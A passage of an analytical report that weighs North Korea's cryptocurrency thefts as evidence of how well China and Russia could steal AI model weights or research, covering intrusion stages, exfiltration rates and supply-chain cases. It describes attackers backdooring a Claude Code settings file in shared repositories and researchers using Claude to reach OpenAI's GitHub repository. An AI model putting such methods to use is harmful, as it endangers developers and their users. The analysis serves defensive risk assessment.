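At the end of 2025, the blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that North Korea had stolen at least $6.75 billion in cryptocurrency, about $2 billion of it that year. The thefts from Drift, KelpDAO and Binance, and the $387 million that Donnelly says North Korea took from the exchange Bitget in September 2026, bring the total to about $14 billion before subtracting what others froze or recovered. More than half of that comes from Binance and Bybit. Although the total is large, it includes only a few cases that help us judge how North Korea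 does against strong defenders.

### Sony and Bangladesh Bank

The older cases have the same mixture of skilled attackers and poor defences. In November 2014, hackers wiped thousands of computers at Sony Pictures and published its emails, staff records and unreleased films. The FBI blamed North Korea, which was angry about a Sony comedy in which two journalists set out to kill Kim Jong Un. An FBI official told the US Senate that the malware would probably have got past 90 per cent of the defences in private industry. But reporters also found passwords in the leaked files, stored in a folder called "Password". The official's estimate is compatible with Sony having poor security, because most companies were badly protected in 2014 and getting past 90 per cent of them was easier than it sounds.

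The 2016 attack on Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, is the most instructive of the older cases because it partly failed. The hackers got in through emails from a fictitious job applicant and stayed in the network for about a year. In February 2016 they used the bank's connection to SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks send payment instructions, to order 35 transfers totaling $951 million from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

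Most of the money never moved. The Federal Reserve held up 30 of the orders, partly because the destination branch in Manila was on Jupiter Street and "Jupiter" was also the name of a ship under sanctions. Another $20 million went to Sri Lanka and came back after a bank queried a misspelling of "foundation". That left $81 million, most of which disappeared through casinos in the Philippines. A Bangladeshi police investigator told Reuters that the bank had no firewall and had connected its SWIFT computers with second-hand network switches costing $10.

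Bangladesh Bank is therefore a poor example of a strong defender, although it was a central bank with billions in reserves. The theft does show that breaking in and getting away with the money are separate problems. The hackers fully succeeded at breaking in, but they got away with less than a tenth of the money they tried to steal, because of checks by people outside the bank and some bad luck.

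### Could the victims have prevented it?

A sceptic can name a standard precaution against almost every stage of the Binance theft. Shah's (2026) analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies is titled *The Largest Crypto Heist in History Could Have Been Avoided*. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, told Reuters that experts and officials had been warning about North Korea's fake job interviews for years. TraderTraitor had used almost the same trick in 2024 against the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin, sending a coding test to an employee of the company that supplied its wallet software. DMM lost about $300 million, and the FBI published an account of the method.

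If the special-case view is right about this, North Korea succeeded mostly because its victims were careless. A company that got basic security right would be safe from North Korea, and we would learn nothing from these thefts about how it would fare against China.

Most break-ins at strong companies are avoidable too. In 2023, Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft, which spends more on security than almost anyone, and read the email of senior American officials. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and should never have happened, but few people took this to mean that Microsoft was an easy target.

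Investigators often reach this verdict because an attack with more steps could have been prevented in more ways, so a long and difficult operation looks especially avoidable afterwards. To attack Binance, the hackers needed an engineer who would run the assignment on a work computer, an AI tool that could reach other people's machines, a powerful token on a laptop, and a signing service that didn't check its instructions. Fixing any one of these would have stopped or at least delayed the attack. But the defenders had to get all of them right before they knew which would matter, on systems that thousands of people were changing every week.

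This reply works better for some of the failures than others. No large company can make sure that none of its engineers will fall for a convincing recruiter, so a good defence has to assume that someone will. But limiting what one laptop can do is well understood, and it matters most around the system that can pay out billions of dollars. The same is true of the delay that Drift lacked and the additional verifiers that KelpDAO lacked. So the sceptic is right that better protection of the central asset would have defeated several of these attacks as the hackers carried them out. It's less clear that the hackers would then have given up. They had already adapted once at Binance, when the company found their June infection, and a group willing to spend five months might have spent longer.

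Many of the victims were rich and had security teams, which suggests that an AI developer shouldn't assume it is free of mistakes like these.

### Are cryptocurrency companies softer than banks?

North Korea used to rob banks. In 2021, American prosecutors accused its hackers of trying to steal more than $1.2 billion from banks in Asia, Europe, Africa and Latin America between 2015 and 2019. Since then, nearly all its large thefts have been from cryptocurrency companies. A natural explanation is that banks improved their security (SWIFT made security rules compulsory for its members after the Bangladesh theft) and the hackers moved to easier victims. If so, North Korea's recent successes were against a young industry with immature defences, and a well-run bank would be a better stand-in for a serious defender.

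But banks can also recover stolen money more easily than exchanges can. Fischer (2026), in *Learning the Hard Way*, a commentary for Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that cryptocurrency is especially vulnerable even leaving aside whether its cyber defences are as good as those of large banks. Stolen cryptocurrency is much easier to launder than ordinary money because its owners are hard to identify, "mixing" services hide where it came from, and trading never closes. Banks can often cancel or reverse a payment, as they did with most of the Bangladesh money.

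If Fischer is right, North Korea would have had good reason to stop targeting banks even if they were as easy to break into as its new targets. Its change of targets is then weak evidence about whose networks are harder to enter. The Bangladesh theft fits this explanation, since the hackers fully controlled the bank's payment terminal and the scheme failed elsewhere. But Bangladesh Bank was unusually badly protected, so we can't safely assume that a large American bank would have been as easy to break into.

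Both explanations are probably partly true. Exchanges are younger than banks, move faster and for years faced much less supervision. They also face far heavier attacks, which have forced the big ones to take North Korea more seriously than most banks now need to. The lower-bound argument depends more on whether exchanges are less well defended than AI developers, and comparing exchanges with banks gives only indirect evidence of that.

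### The attacks that failed

Binance's count of 57 stopped threats is one of the few public figures on North Korea's failures, which rarely make the news. Barnhart responded that the company was "just getting barraged". If each of the 57 had been a separate robbery attempt, and the October theft had been the only success, the hackers would have succeeded in 1 of 58 attempts, or about 1.7 per cent. This estimate is very rough because a "threat" could be anything from a fake job application to an infected laptop, and Binance could count only the threats it noticed and decided for itself which ones looked North Korean.

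Even a success rate that low is dangerous for a company that faces so many attempts. Suppose a company stops 98 per cent of attacks and faces 58 a year. If the attacks are independent, the chance that it stops them all is 0.98 to the power of 58, or about 31 per cent, so in most years at least one gets through.

The attacks weren't independent, however. Binance detected and cleaned up the June infection, so it may well be one of the 57, but the hackers learned from it which engineers to pursue in October. A failed attack can make the next one easier, so counting it only as a win for the defenders overstates their strength.

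Companies have also caught North Koreans during or soon after hiring. In 2024 the security-training firm KnowBe4 hired a software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen identity. Its security team noticed malware loading onto the new employee's laptop and cut the laptop off within about half an hour. In 2025 the exchange Kraken spotted a suspicious applicant and continued the interviews to study their methods. Both companies chose to publicise their successes, and nobody knows how many other cases stayed private or went unnoticed.

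Selection also happens earlier, when the hackers choose whom to attack. They can study many companies and put most of their effort into the ones that look weakest. The victims would then be weaker than the average rich company, and North Korea's record would overstate its chances against a target that it couldn't swap for an easier one. The hackers probably chose Drift and KelpDAO this way, because each had a weakness that an outsider could have found in public information about its setup.

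This explanation works less well for the big exchanges, because there are so few of them. Bybit, Bitget and Binance were all among the ten or so largest in the world, and each lost hundreds of millions of dollars or more in the twenty months from February 2025. Anyone can see transfers on a public blockchain, so an exchange could hardly have hidden a theft of that size. We don't know how many attempts the hackers made, but we know roughly how many large exchanges there were. Three out of ten in twenty months is a chance of nearly one in five per exchange per year.

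With only three cases, the true rate could easily be half or double that. The rate also depends on North Korea's willingness to attack as well as its capability, because an exchange that faces dozens of attempts in a year is more likely to be breached than one that faces two.

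## Are China and Russia at least as capable?

Even if we count Binance and Bybit as strong defenders, North Korea's success against them sets a minimum for what China and Russia can do only if those countries match it in the skills it used. The published comparisons of cyber power that rank both countries well above North Korea mostly measure other things, though many people rely on these rankings to assume that China and Russia have those skills.

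### What the rankings measure

In 2021, the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, sorted 15 countries into three tiers by cyber power. The United States was alone in the first. TRT World reported that China and Russia were in the second, for countries with world-leading strengths in some categories, and that North Korea was in the third. Only two of the study's seven categories, intelligence-gathering and offensive capability, have much to do with breaking into a company. The rest cover subjects such as strategy, defence at home and diplomatic influence.

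According to NK News, the IISS called North Korea's hacking operations unsophisticated and said that a shortage of skilled people held them back, while outside experts replied that this underestimated the hackers. The thefts since 2021 support the outside experts' view. The IISS also had doubts about Russia. Breaking Defense quotes it as saying that Russia had not made "top-end surgical cyber capabilities" for high-intensity warfare a priority, but stealing from a company doesn't require those capabilities.

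Harvard's index covers 30 countries and eight objectives, from watching a country's own population to shaping technical standards. For each objective, Voo, Hemani and Cassidy (2022), in *National Cyber Power Index 2022*, average a country's capability scores, multiply the result by a measure of how strongly the country pursues that objective, and add up the eight products:

Total = sum of (capability × intent) over the eight objectives.

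A country that devotes itself to one objective can therefore earn at most an eighth of the maximum total score from it. North Korea ranks first for amassing wealth but only 14th overall, because it is 25th for foreign intelligence and last for national defence. China is second both overall and for wealth. Russia is third overall but scores nothing for wealth, because its government doesn't openly aim to raise money by hacking and the ranking excludes its ties to criminal gangs.

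The index's score for offensive capability is the part closest to premise 2. It ranks Russia second, China third and North Korea eighth, but even this is weak evidence. Voo and colleagues say that they don't measure technical capability, and they had to estimate ten of North Korea's 29 capability indicators, including the size of its military cyber staff. The capability score for wealth only counts publicly known attacks for money, so it shows that North Korea robs more often than China but not that China would be worse at it.

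*Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index* (Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues, 2024) is based on a 2021 survey that asked experts where cybercriminals operate. In the scores that Tripwire reproduces, Russia is first with 58.39, China third with 27.86 and North Korea seventh with 10.61. The survey excluded state hackers, according to Digital Watch's *Most cybercrimes originate from Russia, Ukraine, and China, experts say*, and that should have removed nearly all North Korean hacking. North Korea's seventh place suggests that some experts counted theft by state hackers anyway. Russia's score mostly indicates how much criminal talent its government could draw on.

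### Who attacks technology companies most?

In June 2026, news reports disagreed about whether China or North Korea leads attacks on technology companies, although they were describing the same study by the security firm CrowdStrike. The study, which covered April 2025 to March 2026, found that Chinese groups carried out more than 58 per cent of "state-sponsored targeted intrusions" in the sector. It also attributed 47 per cent of "state-sponsored hands-on-keyboard operations", in which a person works inside the victim's systems instead of relying on malware, to a single North Korean group, FAMOUS CHOLLIMA.

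The two shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the first excludes FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, the group that places North Korean IT workers in foreign companies. CrowdStrike left it out because its volume would have skewed the figures. TechInformed gives the breakdown without it as China 58.5 per cent, North Korea 22, Iran 14.6 and Russia 4.9. The 47 per cent includes the group, so it consists largely of people who got jobs under false names, mainly for the money.

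In the description of its podcast episode *China Targets Technology to Steal AI Capabilities It Can't Build*, CrowdStrike calls the 58 per cent "interactive intrusions", another name for hands-on-keyboard operations. If both figures count the same kind of event, we can add the missing group back into the total. The others then share the remaining 53 per cent, so China accounts for about 31 per cent of the total and North Korea for about 59 per cent. North Korea therefore leads only if the IT workers count as attackers; otherwise China leads easily.

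The headline of Collins (2026), *North Korea accounts for almost half of all attacks against tech industry*, is wrong on either reading. Ordinary criminals carried out 65 per cent of the hands-on operations against technology companies, so FAMOUS CHOLLIMA carried out at most about 16 per cent. The underlying numbers may also be small, because the four percentages in the breakdown exactly match 24, 9, 6 and 2 intrusions out of 41, though multiples of those numbers would also fit.

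A count of cyberattacks across all industries puts North Korea ahead of China and Russia. Park (2026), in *State-sponsored cyberattacks from N. Korea, China, Russia rise 7.5% in 1st half*, reports figures from the security firm S2W that imply about 158 attacks by the three countries in the first half of 2026. Herald Economy's *북한, 한국 노린 해킹 늘었다…AI·딥페이크까지 악용* (2026) attributes 99 attacks to North Korea, apparently from the same count. As a South Korean firm, S2W probably sees more of North Korea's activity than of any other country's.

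These counts depend on both capability and willingness, so they can't be used to rank the three states by skill. Russia's 4.9 per cent, for instance, probably reflects its interest in governments and the war in Ukraine more than any lack of ability.

### The comparison skill by skill

The table shows whether each country is at least as good as North Korea at the skills that could matter in an attack on an AI developer, judging by public evidence.

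| Skill | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and money | Holds | Money holds; staff unknown |
| Zero-days | Holds | Probably holds |
| Supply-chain compromise | Holds | Holds |
| Moving through a company unnoticed | Holds | Holds |
| Deceiving employees online | Unknown | Unknown, but any gap looks small |
| Getting hired under a false identity | Fails on the public record | Fails on the public record |
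| Recruiting insiders | Holds | Holds |
| Using domestic companies and contractors | Holds | Holds |

### Staff and money

China has far more hackers than North Korea by any estimate, and its economy is hundreds of times larger. Russia's economy is also many times the size of North Korea's, so Russia could easily outspend North Korea on any operation it cared about.

Russia's staff numbers are much less certain. Zecurion, a Russian security company, estimated in 2017 that the country had about 1,000 state hackers and spent $300 million a year on them. By then, South Korea already put North Korea's total at 6,000. But Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, guessed that more than 1,000 engineers had worked on Russia's SolarWinds operation alone. Neither figure is reliable, but if Zecurion was even roughly right, Russia earned its reputation for hacking with a smaller force than North Korea's, and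 headcounts are a poor guide to skill.

### Zero-days

Each year Google counts the zero-days that its researchers know attackers have used. The latest edition, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counts 90 for 2025. It attributes at least ten of them to Chinese espionage groups, compared with five in 2024 and twelve in 2023. It attributes none to North Korea, compared with five in 2024.

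The figures do not include a separate count for Russia. According to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026), state espionage groups in China, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere used or probably used 15 of the 90. At least ten of those are attributed to China, which leaves at most five for all other states. Older cases suggest that Russia can obtain zero-days when it wants them. Its military intelligence service, the GRU, exploited an unknown flaw in Microsoft Outlook for months before Microsoft fixed it in March 2023.

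Google could attribute only 42 of the 90, and it can't count what nobody found. Chinese groups concentrate on routers, firewalls and similar "edge" devices, most of which can't run the security software that would detect an intruder. The count for China is therefore more likely too low than too high.

China also has a system for finding and sharing these flaws. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told Cybersecurity Dive that it includes industry, academia and government. Charrier and colleagues see signs that Chinese groups now share attack code that only the best-resourced groups once had. They also describe a 2025 campaign using malware named BRICKSTORM, in which Chinese hackers targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code, which can help hackers find new flaws in a company's products and use them to attack its customers. In October 2025,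 F5, an American maker of network equipment, disclosed a theft of this kind, which press reports blamed on China. State hackers had been in its systems for a long time and had taken source code and notes on flaws that F5 hadn't yet fixed.

China is clearly ahead at exploiting zero-days, but they played little part in North Korea's biggest thefts. North Korea robbed Bybit in a year when Google attributed no zero-days to it. However, in August 2024 Microsoft reported that the North Korean group Citrine Sleet had used a zero-day in the Chromium browser against cryptocurrency targets, so samczsun's statement that North Korea had never done this is too strong.

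### Supply-chain compromise

North Korea has succeeded at supply-chain attacks. Its hackers carried out the Bybit theft through the wallet supplier Safe, and they also compromised the Axios package, which CrowdStrike says developers download 100 million times a week.

Russia's best-known operation of this type was at least as good. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold network-management software called Orion to large companies and government departments. Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, were in its network by 2019. They installed a program that detected when SolarWinds' computers were assembling a new version of Orion. The program swapped in one altered file and then put the original back. SolarWinds signed the result as genuine and began sending it to customers in March 2020.

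About 18,000 customers installed a tampered version. The malware stayed inactive for up to two weeks, and the hackers followed up at only about 100 companies and nine US government agencies. They stole hacking tools from the security firm FireEye and looked at some of Microsoft's source code. Nobody noticed until December 2020, when FireEye investigated an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account.

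The Axios compromise reached more computers than SolarWinds, but outsiders spotted it within hours. SolarWinds went undetected for nine months after the first tampered update, even by cybersecurity companies. It took longer to prepare, and the SVR gave up most of the access it had gained in order to stay hidden.

China has carried out similar attacks for years. In 2025, hackers whom researchers link to China took over part of the service that delivered updates for Notepad++, a text editor popular with programmers. For about six months, they sent tampered updates to only a few chosen users.

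### Moving through a company unnoticed

China and Russia both broke into Microsoft in 2023. This is probably the best test of their capability, because Microsoft is richer than any cryptocurrency exchange and sells security products.

The Chinese group had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, which show that a user has already logged in. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have retired it in 2021. Because of a second mistake, its business email service also accepted tokens signed with this key, so the hackers could forge tokens to get into other organisations' mailboxes. They read email at 22 organisations for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 messages from the US State Department, whose staff discovered the intrusion. When the US government's review board reported in 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the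 key.

In November 2023, hackers from Russia's SVR used a simpler method, trying common passwords on a number of accounts until one worked. That account belonged to an old test system and had no multifactor login, but an application connected to the system had wide permissions in Microsoft's main corporate network. The hackers used the application to read the email of senior executives and security staff, partly to find out what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft noticed the intrusion in January 2024 and said two months later that the hackers had used passwords and other secrets from the stolen emails to get into some of its source code and internal systems.

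Anyone who discounts North Korea's success because Binance made avoidable mistakes should discount these Chinese and Russian successes for the same reason. That would weaken the case that any of the three states can beat really good defences, but it wouldn't suggest that North Korea is more capable than the other two.

Chinese hackers can also stay inside large networks for a long time. The group Salt Typhoon got into at least nine American telecoms companies, including AT&T and Verizon, and remained in some for more than a year. It reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps and collected records of who had called whom. In August 2025, the United States and its allies said that the hackers had succeeded in exploiting publicly known flaws in network equipment, and that investigators had not seen them use any zero-days.

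North Korea's hackers can be patient too, as the five months at Binance show, but they only have to stay hidden until they take the money. Chinese and Russian hackers have stayed hidden for longer, inside companies with at least as much to spend on defence.

### Deceiving employees

There is much less evidence that China and Russia are at least as good at running fake job interviews, the skill that got North Korea into Binance. North Korea's hackers have run these interviews often enough to become very good at them.

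Russia has come close. In 2025, Google and the Canadian research group Citizen Lab described how hackers posed as a US State Department official and wrote to Keir Giles, a British expert on Russia, for weeks. Without sending him any malware, they talked him through creating a special password for his email account, which he gave them because he believed he was joining a government system. Google thought the hackers might belong to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. In 2023, SVR hackers also posed as technical support staff on Microsoft Teams to get people at about 40 organisations to approve fraudulent logins.

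In 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that Chinese intelligence agents had contacted more than 20,000 people in Britain on professional networking sites. But these agents usually want people to talk or sell documents, which takes a different kind of persuasion from getting an engineer to install something.

Chinese hackers often break in by attacking equipment rather than deceiving engineers. CrowdStrike found that 40 per cent of the vulnerabilities they exploited in 2025 were in internet-facing edge devices. One Chinese group tried common passwords at more than 340 organisations. Chinese hackers may be worse than North Korea's at deceiving engineers, or they may rarely need to do it, and we can't tell which from the public evidence.

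If there is a gap, it probably wouldn't last long once China decided to close it. The FBI and several security firms have published detailed accounts of the fake interviews, and China has plenty of fluent English speakers and programmers. A new team would make mistakes at first, and North Korea's years of practice might give it an advantage for a while. That advantage would matter more for an attack in the next few months than for one in two years.

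North Korea is also ahead at getting people hired under false identities. No public case shows China or Russia placing thousands of remote workers in foreign companies. But a state that can recruit someone who already works at the target has less need to do this.

### Spies and recruited insiders

China has many ways to recruit an engineer at an American technology company, while North Korea has few beyond paying accomplices to run laptop farms. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, arranged for a GE Aviation engineer to speak at a university in Nanjing in 2017 and afterwards asked for company files. The FBI was watching by then, and a US court later sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison. American prosecutors also say that Chinese intelligence officers recruited two employees in the Suzhou office of a French aerospace company, one of whom infected a colleague's laptop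 with malware.

In the Suzhou case, hackers worked with an insider. An insider can plant the first piece of malware without having to fool anyone, and tell the hackers which machines matter. North Korea's IT workers could do the same once hired, but a new remote employee usually has less access and is trusted less than someone who has worked at the company for years.

Russia has long recruited spies, including some who worked in technology. In July 2025, a Dutch court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked for the chip companies ASML and NXP to three years in prison for passing technical information to Russia.

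### Domestic companies and contractors

China's government can call on a large technology industry. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to assist intelligence work, and since 2021 companies have had to report newly discovered software flaws to the government within 48 hours. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that these reports also reach the Ministry of State Security, which could exploit the flaws before anyone fixes them.

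Private contractors also do some of the hacking. In February 2024, someone leaked internal documents from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that broke into foreign networks for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. American prosecutors later said the company charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it hacked. The leak also showed poorly paid staff and disappointed customers, so a big contracting industry doesn't guarantee good work.

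Russia relies more on criminals. According to an American indictment, two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, directed criminal hackers who broke into Yahoo in 2014 and took data on at least 500 million accounts. The officers wanted to read the email of journalists and officials, and one of the hackers also used the access to make money.

North Korea has no comparable industry at home, but it partly makes up for this by using people in China and Russia to house its workers and launder its money.

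### Known attempts on AI developers

In October 2024, OpenAI said that a suspected Chinese group it called SweetSpecter had sent its employees emails with malware attached. The sender claimed to be a ChatGPT user who needed help. OpenAI's email filters blocked the messages to work accounts. This was an ordinary phishing attempt, far less elaborate than what North Korea did to Binance, and it is weak evidence about what China could do if it made a serious effort.

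Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, did much better as an insider. Over about a year from May 2022, Ding copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the chips and software behind Google's AI supercomputers. Ding pasted the material into a note-taking program on a work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which got them past Google's monitoring. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, finding that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government. No intelligence service seems to have directed the theft, however. Ding had founded an AI company in China and was looking for investors.

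Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can copy some of a model's abilities without a break-in or access to its weights. In April 2026, the White House accused groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American AI models. According to CoinGeek, the White House said that the groups used tens of thousands of accounts to avoid detection. A state that can get what it wants this way has less reason to risk stealing the weights.

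CrowdStrike says that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target" for China, but it infers this more from China's industrial policy than from particular break-ins. Russia's nearest thing to an attack on an AI developer is the 2023 break-in at Microsoft, whose data centres ran OpenAI's models at the time. The Chinese group with the signing key had been in Microsoft's systems a few months earlier. Both groups seem to have been after email, and nothing Microsoft has published suggests that either went after the models.

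## Does skill at robbing crypto firms carry over to AI developers?

China and Russia appear to match North Korea at most of the skills needed to attack an AI developer. But North Korea has shown its skills mainly against cryptocurrency companies. If its hackers succeed because they understand wallets and payments, their thefts are poor evidence of what they could do to an AI developer. This specialisation objection is easier to assess if we split an intrusion into stages, because some stages look much the same at both kinds of company.

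| Stage | At an exchange | At an AI developer | Does North Korea's skill carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Deceive an engineer, or tamper with software the company uses | The same | Yes |
| Moving around inside | Steal passwords and tokens, tamper with shared code | The same | Mostly |
| Reaching the asset | Make the payment system sign a transfer | Get onto a machine that holds the weights, or open research files | Partly |
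| Getting it out | Send a transfer, final within minutes | Copy terabytes unnoticed, or a few pages of text | Little for weights, fully for research |
| Using it | Launder the money | Run the model or apply the research | No |

Each stage depends on the ones before it, so the chance of a complete theft is a product:

P(theft) = P(getting in) × P(moving to the right machines) × P(reaching the asset) × P(getting it out)

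Each factor after the first is conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded. No factor can exceed 1, so the product of the first two is at least as large as the whole product. North Korea's success rate against exchanges is therefore a minimum for how often its hackers get deep inside one. The real figure is probably higher, because they sometimes get in and leave with nothing, as they did at Binance in June 2026.

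The thefts from Bybit, Bitget and Binance suggest that a large exchange has, very roughly, a one in five chance of being robbed each year. If hackers put the same effort into an AI developer that was equally easy to enter, they would gain an engineer's access in at least one year out of five. If they could then steal the weights one time in ten and valuable research nine times in ten, the yearly risk would be about 2 per cent for the weights and 18 per cent for the research. The one in ten and nine in ten are invented, but they show how the objection could be mostly right about weights and still mostly wrong about research.

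### Getting in and moving around

Tricking an engineer into running a program works much the same way whatever the engineer's employer sells. In a campaign called Contagious Interview, North Korean hackers pose as recruiters and get software developers to run malicious code as part of a job application. They compromised 30,000 devices and stole at least $10.71 million in cryptocurrency, according to The Hacker News' *Contagious Interview Campaign Compromises 30,000 Devices, Steals $10.71M in Crypto* (2026). That is about $360 a device, so most devices probably held little or no cryptocurrency. The hackers' method takes little effort and works on programmers in general, and they use it to look for cryptocurrency. However, many of the victims were probably individuals using their own machines, and a large AI company's laptops should be harder to infect.

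The methods UNC1069 used against cryptocurrency companies in 2026 would also work elsewhere. *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises Google's account, in which fake recruiters sent their targets to a false meeting page that asked them to run a "diagnostic" script to fix a problem with the call. Once inside, the hackers went to the company's internal code repositories and changed a settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Any colleague who then downloaded the code and opened Claude Code in that folder downloaded a backdoor. The hackers named their access tokens after Microsoft's Copilot assistant to make the tokens look routine.

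None of this required knowledge of cryptocurrency. Engineers at AI developers share code and use coding assistants at least as much as engineers at exchanges do. The hackers would have to learn which employees can access the weights or the best research, but they could learn much of that from one infected laptop, as they did at Binance.

In September 2026, outside researchers used Claude to gain access to OpenAI's repository on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude*). There were three of them, according to the title of CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). If three people could do this with a commercial AI model, a state's hackers probably could too.

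### Reaching the weights

More of North Korea's experience is specific to cryptocurrency at this stage. At Bybit, Drift and KelpDAO, the hackers exploited the way cryptocurrency companies authorise payments, which has no close equivalent at an AI developer.

The Binance theft is more relevant because the hackers made a trusted system follow their instructions to send money out, which was its normal job. The servers that run an AI model also take instructions, but their job is to produce answers. Hackers who took control of those instructions could use an unreleased model without restrictions, which might be very valuable, but they wouldn't have its weights.

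But a developer does have to copy the weights inside the company, from the machines that trained the model to the many machines that run it, and someone who can start a program on one of those machines may be able to read them. Stealing tokens is a general skill, and a token like the one the hackers stole at Binance could be just as dangerous if it gave them control over the machines that run a model.

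A developer can make this much harder with the copy-resistant interfaces that RAND asks for from SL3 upwards, since most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file. The leading developers may not have reached that level. Security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither had fully reached level 3. Binance looked closer to SL2 on the path the hackers took, so the weights may be better guarded than Binance's wallets were, but probably not by much.

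### Getting the weights out

Most of the money stolen at Binance was gone after about twenty minutes. An instruction to transfer money contains very little data, whatever the sum, but copying even one terabyte of model weights in that time would take a connection carrying more than 800 megabytes a second. Large data centres have such connections, but sending that much data to an unfamiliar address ought to set off an alarm.

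The thieves could instead copy the weights out slowly. The hackers spent about five months on Binance. Over 150 days, two terabytes comes to about 13 gigabytes a day, or 150 kilobytes a second, which is roughly the traffic of one continuous video call. A security team at a large company could easily miss that much traffic. But the thieves would have to stay hidden for the whole period, and by the end the developer might have a better model. They could save time by compressing the weights first. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, but usually makes the model somewhat worse.

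Interrupting a theft also does more to protect weights than money. A thief who has to stop halfway through emptying a wallet keeps half the money, but half of a model's layers are close to useless. Once a theft is complete, however, defenders can do less about stolen weights than stolen money. Binance and its partners froze or intercepted nearly half of what the hackers took, but nobody can freeze a copied file.

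The exchange thefts can't set a lower bound on North Korea's ability to carry out this stage of a weights theft, because the hackers never had to move a large file out of an exchange unnoticed. This difference hardly matters for stealing research, since hackers can send a few pages of text out of a company as easily as a transfer instruction.

North Korea has copied large amounts of data from other kinds of victim. In May 2024, South Korean police said that North Korean hackers had taken 1,014 gigabytes from South Korea's court system between January 2021 and February 2023. The police could identify less than 5 gigabytes of it. In December 2023, police in Seoul said that the North Korean group Andariel had stolen about 1.2 terabytes from South Korean companies and research institutes, including information on anti-aircraft laser weapons.

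North Korea's hackers know how to remove about a terabyte quietly, but doing so at the courts took them just over two years, an average of 1.3 gigabytes a day. At that pace, two terabytes would take about four years. A court system also has much less reason than an AI developer to watch for large outgoing copies. These cases weaken the claim that North Korea can only steal cryptocurrency, but they are modest evidence that it could steal a frontier model's weights.

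### Using what they stole

Laundering is probably the most specialised thing North Korea's thieves do, and it wouldn't help them with a stolen model. North Korea also seems to lack the chips and engineers to make much use of stolen weights or research. That may help explain why it isn't known to have tried to steal a frontier model, but it shouldn't reassure a developer worried about China, which has both the chips and the engineers.

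### The Axios compromise

The clearest known contact between North Korean hackers and a frontier AI developer came through Axios, a free package that programs use to send and receive data over the web. The hackers began with its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. In an account quoted by The Hacker News (2026), Saayman explained that they posed as the founder of a well-known company, copying the look of both the founder and the company. They invited him to a real Slack workspace with the company's branding and channels where people shared LinkedIn posts. They then arranged a Microsoft Teams call, during which he saw a false error message about his system. The deception gave them access to his computer, according to the parts of his account copied to a security mailing list in *Re* (Solar Designer, 2026).

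*North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hackers then took over the account that published Axios and changed its email address to one of their own. They released two malicious versions, which were available from 00:21 to 03:20 UTC on 31 March 2026. Installing either version also installed a second package, which immediately ran a script. The script checked whether it was on Windows, macOS or Linux, downloaded a matching backdoor and tried to erase its own traces. The backdoor contacted the hackers' server every 60 seconds and could list files and run commands.

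Larsen and colleagues, who work for Google, attribute the attack to UNC1069. The backdoor was an updated version of one the group had used before, and the hackers' server had received connections through a private network address that the group had also used. It isn't clear how many people installed the poisoned versions, but SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* reports that the security firm Huntress found signs of compromise on 135 machines.

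OpenAI was one of the organisations that ran the poisoned code. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), an automated job downloaded and ran one of the poisoned versions on 31 March. The job was part of the process for signing the company's Mac apps, including ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. It had access to the certificate that Macs use to verify that an app comes from OpenAI. With that certificate, the hackers could have made their own malware look like OpenAI's software.

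OpenAI concluded that the hackers had probably not obtained the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the certificate became available to the job. It still treated the certificate as stolen, replaced it, hired an outside forensic firm and gave users until 8 May to update their apps. OpenAI found no evidence that the hackers had reached user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software.

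The cause was a mistake in how OpenAI had set up the job. The job referred to outside code by a label that can point to different versions over time, and it had no minimum waiting period for new packages. A one-day wait would have kept out the poisoned versions, which were online for only about three hours.

The case shows that North Korean hackers can get their code into a frontier AI developer's build process without using any skill specific to cryptocurrency. They did this by deceiving one person who didn't work for the developer. Supply-chain attacks like this one also reach companies that hold no cryptocurrency. John Hultquist of Google told The Hacker News (2026) that North Korean hackers have "deep experience" with these attacks, which they have historically used to steal cryptocurrency.

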